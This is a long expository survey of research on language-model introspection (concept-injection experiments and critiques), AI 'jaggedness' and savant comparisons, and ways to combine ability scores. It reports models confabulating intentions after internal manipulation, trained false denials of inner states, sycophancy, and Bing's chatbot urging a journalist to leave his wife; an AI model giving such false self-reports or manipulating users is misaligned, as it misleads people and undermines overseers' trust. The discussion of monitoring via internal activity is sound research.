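A model might also predict its own behavior better than other models can merely because they differ from it. To show that it is drawing on access to its own inner workings, one would have to compare its predictions with those of a nearly identical model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made roughly this comparison with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training.

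They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, and measured each model's preference as

log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They also asked the models outright which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow a near-twin's. They didn't. The link between answers and probabilities was weak even within a single model, with correlations of at most 0.25, and a second experiment on choosing the next word of a text gave the same result.

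This result is good evidence that a model's answers about grammar are a poor guide to what it would write. It is weaker evidence about introspection, because the questions were about English and not about the model. For example, a model that usually writes "who" can sensibly answer that "whom" is correct. The study also used no special training, whereas Binder and colleagues found little self-knowledge until they trained for it, so both results can be right.

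### Planting a concept

These studies compared what models wrote. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered a model's internal activity and checked whether its report changed, which tests more directly whether that activity affects the report.

Inside the network, the activity for each piece of text is a long list of numbers. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded this activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He could then inject the pattern while the model worked on something else:

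new activity = old activity + *α* × pattern

where *α* is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked the model whether it detected one.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before the concept's name appeared, and identified the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model strongly affected by an injected concept, such as bread, will start writing about it anyway and could then infer the injection from its own words. In one trial the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

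Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in about 20% of trials with 50 concepts, at the best injection strength and network layer. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which rules out a general bias towards yes. Failures were often obvious. When the pattern for "ocean" was injected, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

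In another test, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally answered that this was an accident. If he had also injected the bread pattern into the model's activity before the word, it more often said it had meant to use the word and made up a reason. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model consults its earlier intentions. The report did depend on an internal state, but it was false because Lindsey had chosen the word, so someone who can control that state can also control the report.

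Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in these tests. They were also the most capable models tested, which suggests that the ability may grow with general capability, but among the other Claude models capability was a poor predictor of success. Because of this, and because Opus 4 and 4.1 are long out of date, the results are weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

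Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another repetition, on Gemma 3 27B, before and after the researchers removed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals:

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
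|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The Qwen and Llama figures come from the best layer for each measure and leave out garbled replies. In all four rows, models reported an injection far more often than they correctly named the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" three times out of four. Near misses, such as "boat" for "ocean", would have suggested that it had partly detected the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with a 1970s theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up reasons for their behaviour afterwards.

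Some of the detections are also doubtful. Under injection, Qwen sometimes answered yes when asked whether it felt that it had hands (29% of intelligible replies at one setting) or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as into itself. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald studied further, it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims.

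Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. A yes then proves that there was an injection, but a no lowers the chance of one only from 50% to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. For Gemma without refusals, a yes raises the chance to about 90% and a no lowers it to about 28%. Denials from ordinary models are therefore nearly useless as evidence. The Gemma result suggests that this is because developers train models to deny having thoughts, and the models keep doing so even when a denial is wrong.

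Post-training also seems to create the ability to detect injections. Base models reported an injection about equally often whether or not one had occurred. In the one family of models whose intermediate versions were public, the ability appeared when developers began training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a document about introspection cut Llama 70B's accuracy at detecting injections from 75.2% to 37.9%, but raised a Qwen model's accuracy.

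### What the reports track

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the test requires privileged access, because an outsider who sees only the text can't detect an injection. But they object that "someone altered my activity" and "something odd is going on" are true in exactly the same trials, so the test can't show which of the two a model has detected. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama was close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

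This counts against the idea that the models detect injections in particular, but it counts less against introspection. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread presumably does make bread prominent in its internal activity, so the models may have been right about their state and wrong about its cause. Similarly, a man may blame nerves for a racing heart when the cause was coffee, but still be right that his heart is racing. Singh and colleagues grant in a footnote that a real monitor of internal states could be unable to tell where those states came from.

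Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents its own states as its own, a harder requirement to meet. It is close to Rosenbloom's demand that a self-aware agent sense its model of itself. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the network passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, causal and privileged, but nobody would call the program self-reflective. Singh and colleagues doubt that accuracy scores could supply this evidence, because such a program and a real monitor can give identical answers, so researchers would have to look inside the model.

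In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave small models a prompt with ten labelled words, injected a pattern inside the models at one of the words or at none, and asked which one it was. They scored only the first piece of text in the reply, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own writing and no second model had to judge the answer. Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66% across three models, against 10% for guessing. With random patterns of the same size, accuracy was below chance.

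Zou and colleagues then traced the answer to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different word, that word became the most common answer. This intervention is stronger evidence of a causal route than any score could be.

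The accuracy figures are inflated, though, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model reported a change in most of the trials without one. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues require more, so part of the dispute is over what the word means.

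Other models carried the information without reporting it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that gave the same answer on every trial when asked whether anything had changed, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is chance level. However, its stated confidence was lower after real interventions, with an AUROC of 0.647. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar failure with an internal pattern for pain. The pattern changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, no form of questioning produced more reports of pain than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. When supervising a model, reading its internal activity seems safer than asking it what is happening inside it.

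### Judging a system by its organisation

Some researchers would rather judge self-reflection by how a system is built. Faudemay (2016), in *AGI and reflexivity*, calls a process reflexive if its current state depends on its own earlier states, as well as on its perceptions, actions and emotions. In simplified form,

*Sₜ* = *H*(*W*, *P*, *E*, *A*, *Sₜ₋₁*)

where *S* is the state of the network, *W* its weights, *P* its perceptions, *E* its emotions and *A* the thresholds at which its neurons fire. (Emotions here are variables that shift those thresholds.) Faudemay argues that this requires recurrence, in which the output of the network returns as input. He adds a second property, deliberation, in which a second network checks the first one's sentences before release, and proposes to evaluate systems by how many of these properties they have.

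Even a simple machine can have the first property. A washing machine's next step depends on its last one and on the water temperature, so emotions are the only part it lacks. Faudemay himself thought recurrence was probably not sufficient.

Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, ask for a richer process that examines what a mind is about to do, considers it in a wider context and can stop it. They give the example of Amazon's recruiting software, which lacked such a process and learned to favour men for technical jobs from past decisions. A human recruiter could have asked whether those decisions were fair, but the software had no way to do so. Lewis and Sarkadi found that the main designs of the time had loops for correcting errors but none in which the system represented itself.

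Many systems now have something like this loop. An AI agent can keep its instructions, character and memories in ordinary files, which it reads each time it starts and edits as it works. Holly Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, calls a system autoreflective if it has four abilities:

- It identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it.
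- It can describe parts of its own design, rules or limits.
- It can reason from those descriptions to conclusions about its own condition.
- It can act on the conclusions and take the results back into itself.

A thermometer that sends a reading of 45°C to a phone has none of these abilities. Lewis imagines one that would have them because it works out that sunlight can't explain such a reading at midnight in winter, queries the smoke detector, revises its conclusion and protects its casing. A chatbot character that Lewis made in 2024 didn't qualify. It posed as a dangerous superintelligence, and when she pointed out that it couldn't write the simplest computer program, it didn't take the correction into account.

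Lewis applied the criteria to posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and argues that three of the agents met them. This evidence has the same weakness as the elephant poem. An agent that writes about its fading memory may be describing its own files or repeating what other agents and manuals have written about such files.

Agents do make the causal question easier to answer, because anyone with access can edit their files. A tester could take two copies of an agent, remove one copy's permission to save notes, and ask each whether it will remember the conversation tomorrow. If only the copy that can still save notes says yes, the answers depend on the agents' actual permissions. The agents would still have no privileged access, since the tester can read the permissions too. They would be like a man with amnesia who relies on his diary, which isn't introspection but helps him plan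 his day better than he could without it.

Whether a system has a loop that returns its output as input doesn't settle whether it can report on itself. The models in Zou and colleagues' study reported an internal change before they had written anything, so no output had yet returned as input. The model with the pain pattern had the information inside it but didn't report it. A system's organisation is a better guide to what it can do with its reports. A model with fixed weights and no notes can't learn from last week's mistake, even if it described the mistake accurately at the time.

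### Why this doesn't settle consciousness

Passing these tests would not settle whether a model is conscious, although people usually treat a human report of a feeling as a sign of conscious experience. Comșa and Shanahan separate two meanings of "introspection", the process of reaching a report from information about one's own state and the experience of being in that state. Their criterion covers only the process, and they presume that Gemini's temperature report came with no experience. Lindsey and Holly Lewis also set the question of consciousness aside.

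A phone can report that its battery is at 12%. The report is accurate, the battery's state causes it, and the phone gets the figure more easily than an outsider with a voltmeter could. Few people conclude from this that the phone has feelings. Similarly, if a model someday reliably reports a pattern representing pain that researchers have injected into it, this will show that it can access a representation of pain. It won't show that the model feels pain, since a person reading a novel about toothache also represents pain without having any. Failure to report pain is no better evidence that a system doesn't feel it, since babies feel pain but can't report it.

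Binder and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that introspection could help to show whether a model has feelings or desires, because its reports would no longer just echo its training text. If a model proved reliable about states that researchers can check, it would deserve some trust about states they can't. This argument depends on self-knowledge carrying over from one subject to another, and so far it has carried over badly. Models trained to predict their own short replies showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Even if self-knowledge did carry over, researchers couldn't confirm a report of a feeling, because they would have nothing to compare it with, as they do when a model reports a concept they injected.

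## Is a system with superhuman skills and odd gaps general, or a savant?

Language models have uneven abilities, and their self-knowledge is uneven too, working on one kind of question and failing on the next. Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost 98% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, yet it was consistently right on only about 74% of the question families in Humanity's First Exam, whose questions people find easy. Some researchers call such a system general because it can do so much, and others compare it to a savant.

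### Savant syndrome in people

A person with savant syndrome has a developmental condition or a cognitive impairment, along with at least one outstanding skill. The autistic artist Stephen Wiltshire can draw a highly detailed cityscape from memory. Calendar calculators can name the weekday of any date over several decades, sometimes centuries. According to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, savant skills usually fall into five areas: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skills. Savants usually have an outstanding memory, but only within their area. About half of them are autistic. The skills normally appear in early childhood, though a few people have acquired them after a brain injury or disease.

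*Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* describes a savant's talent as far above the same person's overall level. Only a *prodigious* savant has a skill beyond anything in the general population. A man who struggles to read a menu but adds up a bill as fast as an average shopkeeper could be a savant, though not a prodigious one. Reports of autistic talents vary with the criteria researchers use, according to *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014).

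*Explaining and inducing savant skills* proposes that most brains package raw information into labels before a person becomes aware of it. Most people glancing at a street see "a row of houses", while a savant may have access to the number and position of the windows. The theory would also explain why savants can remember detail without understanding it.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) reports that many autistic people object to the label "savant," partly because it feeds a stereotype. It cites the scholar Joseph Straus, who would treat savant skills as part of the normal variation in human ability.

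### Schneider's savant systems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider classed the chatbots of the time as savant systems, far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they invented facts, agreed too readily with their users, repeated the biases in their training data and sometimes behaved erratically. In 2023, for example, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife.

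Schneider thinks these systems are general as well. In her view, a general intelligence combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations, as dogs, octopuses and chatbots do. But chatbots lack *strict AGI*, her term for behaviour that nobody could tell apart from a normal person's on cognitive tasks.

She doubts that anyone will ever build strict AGI, because a developer would have to "dumb down" a system's superhuman skills to human level, and she sees no reason why anyone would. A savant system could therefore become a superintelligence, better than people at everything, without ever resembling a person, so people who expect a humanlike machine to appear first as a warning might not get one.

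Her category is very wide, though. It includes a chatbot whose only superhuman skill is writing bad essays quickly, and it would also include a system that outperformed every expert but couldn't read a clock. So we learn little about how many gaps a system has from knowing that it is a savant.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, use Schneider's idea to attack what they call the linear model of intelligence. In this model, narrow AI ranks below human-level AGI, which ranks below superintelligence. A chess program ranks below people even though it beats them at chess, because it can do nothing else.

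They object to using human level as a mark on the scale, partly because the mark moves. People stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. The mark also favours our own species. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and no human can sense electric fields in water.

The mark is also vague. Suppose someone lists every kind of mental task, gives each one a weight and calculates that a system's intelligence is 3.56. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that there is no single thing for such a scale to measure. Picking out a cup on a crowded table takes complex processing, but it is far from clear that it uses the same ability as solving word puzzles.

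On one definition, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Generality is then a matter of degree, and it has so many dimensions that any single score for it would be arbitrary.

This argument rules out less than it seems to. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability, it can't rank lower overall, whatever the weights. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues, so it was ahead under any weighting. The choice of weights matters when each side is better at something, as is usual when comparing a machine with a person.

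Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe how much minds resemble human minds rather than ranking them. They call intelligence *familiar* if it works as human intelligence does and *strange* if it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is mostly more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either. A system can be outwardly familiar because it acts as we do, yet inwardly strange because it produces that behavior by a different process.

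An intelligence unlike ours should make mistakes that people wouldn't. Tiny changes to a photograph can fool vision programs, and critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare these mistakes with optical illusions, which we don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, neither a bizarre mistake on one task nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

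A single strange mistake doesn't show that a system is narrow. But if every failure were excused as merely strange, no evidence could ever show that it was, so a tester has to count how many kinds of task the system fails and how often. A strange gap can also do as much harm as a familiar one. For example, a patient who gets the wrong medicine is no better off if the error was one no human would make.

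### Where the comparison with savants fails

A typical human savant is highly skilled in one or two areas and has low ability elsewhere. The best current systems are closer to the reverse, with strong skills in very many areas and scattered gaps. GPT-6 Astra outscored people with PhDs on graduate-level science questions and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. GPT-5.2, already an old model, matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons across 44 occupations.

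A savant's skill also tends to be useful only in its own area. Knowing the weekday of any date doesn't help someone plan a trip. A language model's skill at reading and writing code, however, helps it with tax returns, travel plans and chemistry, and can sometimes make up for an ability the model lacks.

A person with severe amnesia may be a better human comparison for a system whose main gap is in lasting memory. He can talk, reason and play chess, but he won't remember this morning's visitor. He could not hold down most jobs, but nobody would call him a savant. *AGI as Second Being* (Wang and Ji, 2025) argues that a wide range of abilities is only an imitation of intelligence unless the system can also generate new concepts, connect them with reasons, and sustain its identity by explaining how its views have changed over time. The amnesiac is a counterexample, because he is plainly intelligent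 but can't do the last of these.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness, the unevenness that makes success on one task a poor guide to a similar one. For each task, they calculate how far the system's score *x* is from the human average *μ*, in units of the human standard deviation *σ*:

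*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman score doesn't swamp the rest. The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the system's *z*-scores. It is zero for a system that beats people by the same margin on every task, and also for one that is equally bad at everything. They illustrate the method with two tests:

| | AIME mathematics (out of 15) | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | *z* | *J* |
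|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the *z*-scores. It fell from one model to the next because the newer model improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

These numbers need a human comparison, because individual people are uneven too. Suppose human scores on the two tests are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.45, which is typical of mental tests. The average person would then have a *J* of about 0.4. About one person in 12 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and one in 240 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro is unusual but within the human range.

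The example has two weaknesses. Morris and colleagues describe the people who set the mathematics average as experts, but not those who set the puzzle average, so the model's lead over ordinary adults in mathematics is probably much larger than the table suggests. The tests also have maximum scores. A system with full marks on both would have *z*-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a *J* of 0.47, so it would count as slightly jagged even though it could not have done better.

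Morris and colleagues would use the index alongside a system's *floor*, the general level below which its abilities don't fall. They suggest that jagged systems may tend to assist workers, who can cover the gaps, while smooth ones may suddenly replace workers once they are cheap enough. They expect jaggedness to last, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might close its gaps by teaching itself.

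A model can also be uneven within a single question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a method that tests each question in many wordings. Suppose two models both score 80%. One answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and always fails the other 20. The other answers each of the 100 correctly in eight wordings out of ten. The second model is broader but less reliable, and an ordinary benchmark score would not distinguish them.

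### Why are the systems jagged?

Melanie Mitchell attributes these gaps to the way language models learn. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but models did much worse on such problems than on the originals. Mitchell argues that a model trained to predict words has no body, no drives of its own and no stake in being right, so any picture of the world it has differs from ours.

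This explanation fits the models' trouble with images better than their trouble with the kiwi problem, which requires only reading and arithmetic. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so the models may simply have learned to use them all. Mitchell also quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The results on ARC-AGI-3 since September suggest that at least part of that gap has closed.

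Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute such gaps to missing data. A published essay doesn't show the draft its writer abandoned or the moment she realised that her argument was circular, so a model that learns from the essay gets little of the thinking behind it. Mineault and colleagues use "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. They list metacognition, flexibility, lifelong learning, the ability to think of new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

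Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 for a web page for practising three chess endings, each a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but most often failed because some positions were impossible. Claude Code kept making the same kind of mistake after repeated feedback, although it could have checked each position with chess software already in its program. They see this as a failure of metacognition and flexibility.

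They also examined how success falls off as tasks get longer. If a system were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people, so people's success falls off much more slowly. With these curves, a person and a model that both succeed on half of all 90-minute tasks would succeed on about 20% and 3% of 16-hour tasks, respectively.

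Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from four minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio stayed about the same. Mineault and colleagues infer that models have improved by making fewer mistakes and are no better at recovering from them. However, the human curve comes from a single set of tasks, and some people may have failed short tasks because they lost interest. METR's measurements are also unreliable for tasks of 16 hours or more.

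Mineault and colleagues classified 37 benchmarks that companies had used to present three leading models, to see whether developers measure these abilities. Only ARC-AGI-2 and a simulation of customer support clearly tested the neglected abilities. The researchers propose recording people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity during difficult tasks, and training models on the recordings. They suggest about 500 hours of brain data as a first milestone.

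The evidence so far is only a correlation, and abilities that developers neglect to test may also be hard to teach for other reasons. One of their examples was also soon out of date. In August 2026 they wrote that models still struggled with the unknown rules of the ARC puzzles, but a month later GPT-6 could solve nearly all of them.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a rival explanation, a mathematical theory in which training makes a limited total amount of change to a model's weights. If most of that change serves a few abilities, the others lag behind, and a larger model trained toward the same narrow goal may be just as uneven. They propose setting aside part of the training for neglected abilities.

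An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. Developers could train one copy of a model further on data it already had about a skill such as correcting mistakes, and give another copy the same amount of training on new recordings of people correcting their mistakes. If the first copy improved as much as the second, lack of data would not be the main problem.

### A profile for workplace tasks

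Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to find out which abilities lie behind a system's benchmark scores. They compare the problem to judging a high jumper. Her 85% success rate is of little use unless we know how high the bars were. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height.

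To find the height of each bar, they had two language models rate 19,535 existing benchmark questions from 0 to 5 for how much they demanded of various abilities. They merged abilities that questions tended to demand together, which left eight. A statistical model then estimated each ability from the questions that six systems got right and wrong. The average estimates, on a logarithmic scale, were:

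| Ability | Estimate | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes, and what objects are good for) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
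| Object permanence (tracking things that are out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The six profiles had similar shapes. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37.

The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The top and bottom estimates are 5.3 apart, a factor of about 200 on this scale, but the accuracies differ by only 13 percentage points. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a demand of 4 on one ability is as hard as a demand of 4 on another, so the gaps between abilities depend partly on how they wrote the rating rules. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate statistically from the others. The questions were mostly text, nobody gave them to people for comparison, and several systems were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano.

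Social cognition had the second-highest score, although Mineault and colleagues list social reasoning among the missing abilities. The tests were largely written stories and questions, and a model may do well on those by matching them to similar ones in its training data. Tests of how a model deals with real people might give a different result.

Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work which abilities their tasks required. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do things) were important almost everywhere. To turn a system's profile into one score for each task, the researchers had to decide how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

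### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose one system scores 0.60 on each of ten abilities, and another scores 0.66 on nine of them and 0.06 on the tenth. Both average 0.60. The second system's overall score falls to 0.52 if the tester uses the *geometric mean*, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and to 0.06 if the tester uses the lowest score. Whether it is as general as the first system depends on which measure the tester prefers.

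| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nine at 0.66, one at 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, as published | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because the calculation multiplies the scores together, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. If it had scored 30% for storage, its average would have risen by three points and its geometric mean by 54.

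The choice of measure should depend on what the tasks require. Suppose each score is the chance of success on a task that uses that ability. If each task uses one of the ten abilities, chosen at random, both systems succeed on 60% of tasks and the average is the right measure. If every task needs all ten abilities and failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the ten scores, which is about 0.6% for the even system and 0.14% for the uneven one. The even system then succeeds about four times as often. Most real jobs are somewhere between these extremes.

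Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average hides failures that ought to rule out general intelligence. Human abilities depend on one another, and a complex machine can be only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar comparison between a mind and an engine, although they report an average. Fourati uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

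*Mₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes very negative it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% on this measure, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He starts from 58%, one point above the published total.)

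The formula doesn't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but that figure depends almost entirely on the replacement value. With the same published scores, one hundredth would give about 39% and one trillionth about 4%. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38% on Fourati's combined measure, though that figure would also change with the replacement value.

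Fourati points out that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. The match is probably a coincidence, because the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't test memory from one day to the next. A system that still couldn't store memories could do very well on them while its combined score stayed low.

There is a good case for plain averaging, because it credits every improvement, while the lowest score changes only when the weakest ability does. Strict measures also can't distinguish systems that share a gap. On the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a chess program all have a geometric mean of zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability.

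A zero can also come from how the tester divided up the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% for hearing because it transcribed speech very well and spoke fairly well, but it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati took the geometric mean of those parts, the model's hearing score fell to almost zero. By that method, a person who understands every word but can't keep time to music would also score almost zero for hearing.

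Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the whole curve. The rule for combining scores seems to matter less when comparing systems. Prunty and colleagues used a weighted geometric mean, then tried a wide range of other rules. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairs of systems kept the same order under every rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the best system for 17 of the 18 work activities. The rule matters much more for claims about how close a system is to human level.

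### When does a workaround count as the ability?

Any rule for combining scores needs to settle whether a system has an ability if it uses a substitute for it, such as a long context window or a search engine in place of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutes "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality, which can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. Prunty and colleagues mention other workarounds. A program that tracks where objects are can supply object permanence, and a menu that lists every possible action reduces the need to work out what can be done.

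Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights. But a user has no reason to care whether a memory is stored in the weights or in a file if it works equally well.

A workaround usually falls short when something has to trigger it. If a customer mentions a nut allergy in March and asks a system to plan a dinner in June, a note about the allergy helps only if the system looks for it. The chess software in Mineault and colleagues' test would have exposed every impossible position, but Claude Code never used it for that. So the tester should check whether the system uses the workaround without a reminder.

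A workaround can also fail as the job grows. If a context window holds a million tokens and an office assistant takes in 100,000 a day, the window is full after ten working days, and the assistant has to drop some of the material. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a very full window can overload the model's attention, so that the remembered material interferes with the work. A test that lasts an afternoon would miss both problems.

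It also matters who supplies the workaround. A system that writes its own program to track stock in any warehouse deserves credit for keeping track of things. If engineers have to build a new program for each warehouse, much of the credit belongs to them, and the system can't track stock in a new warehouse until they have built one.

A workaround that passes all these checks should count as the ability, but evaluators should report its conditions with the score. A short-sighted driver who passes her eyesight test with glasses gets a full licence, on the condition that she wears them.

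## Can human common sense check what a system claims to know?

A customer who knows no pharmacology can still catch some of her pharmacist's mistakes. She will question a label that reads "forty tablets with breakfast", but she probably won't notice if the tablets are 10 milligrams and the doctor prescribed 5. People who use AI systems are often in her position, because the system has usually been trained on far more text about the subject than they have read. How many mistakes they can catch depends on what they know without any training in the subject, and on whether the system can persuade them to doubt it.

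### What is common sense?

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defined common sense as a kind of reasoning. A program has it if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it hears and already knows. If told that a glass has smashed on the kitchen floor, such a program would conclude that nobody should walk there barefoot. Douglas Lenat and his colleagues defined common sense as the knowledge that an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* includes both definitions, along with Marvin Minsky's, which covers the things we expect other people to know.

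Minsky's definition explains why common sense is useful between strangers. A driver who stops at a red light counts on the drivers behind her to know she will stop.

Machines had little common sense for decades. In 2012 Adams and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. One of their examples was IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered.

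### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The examiner asks what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first one.

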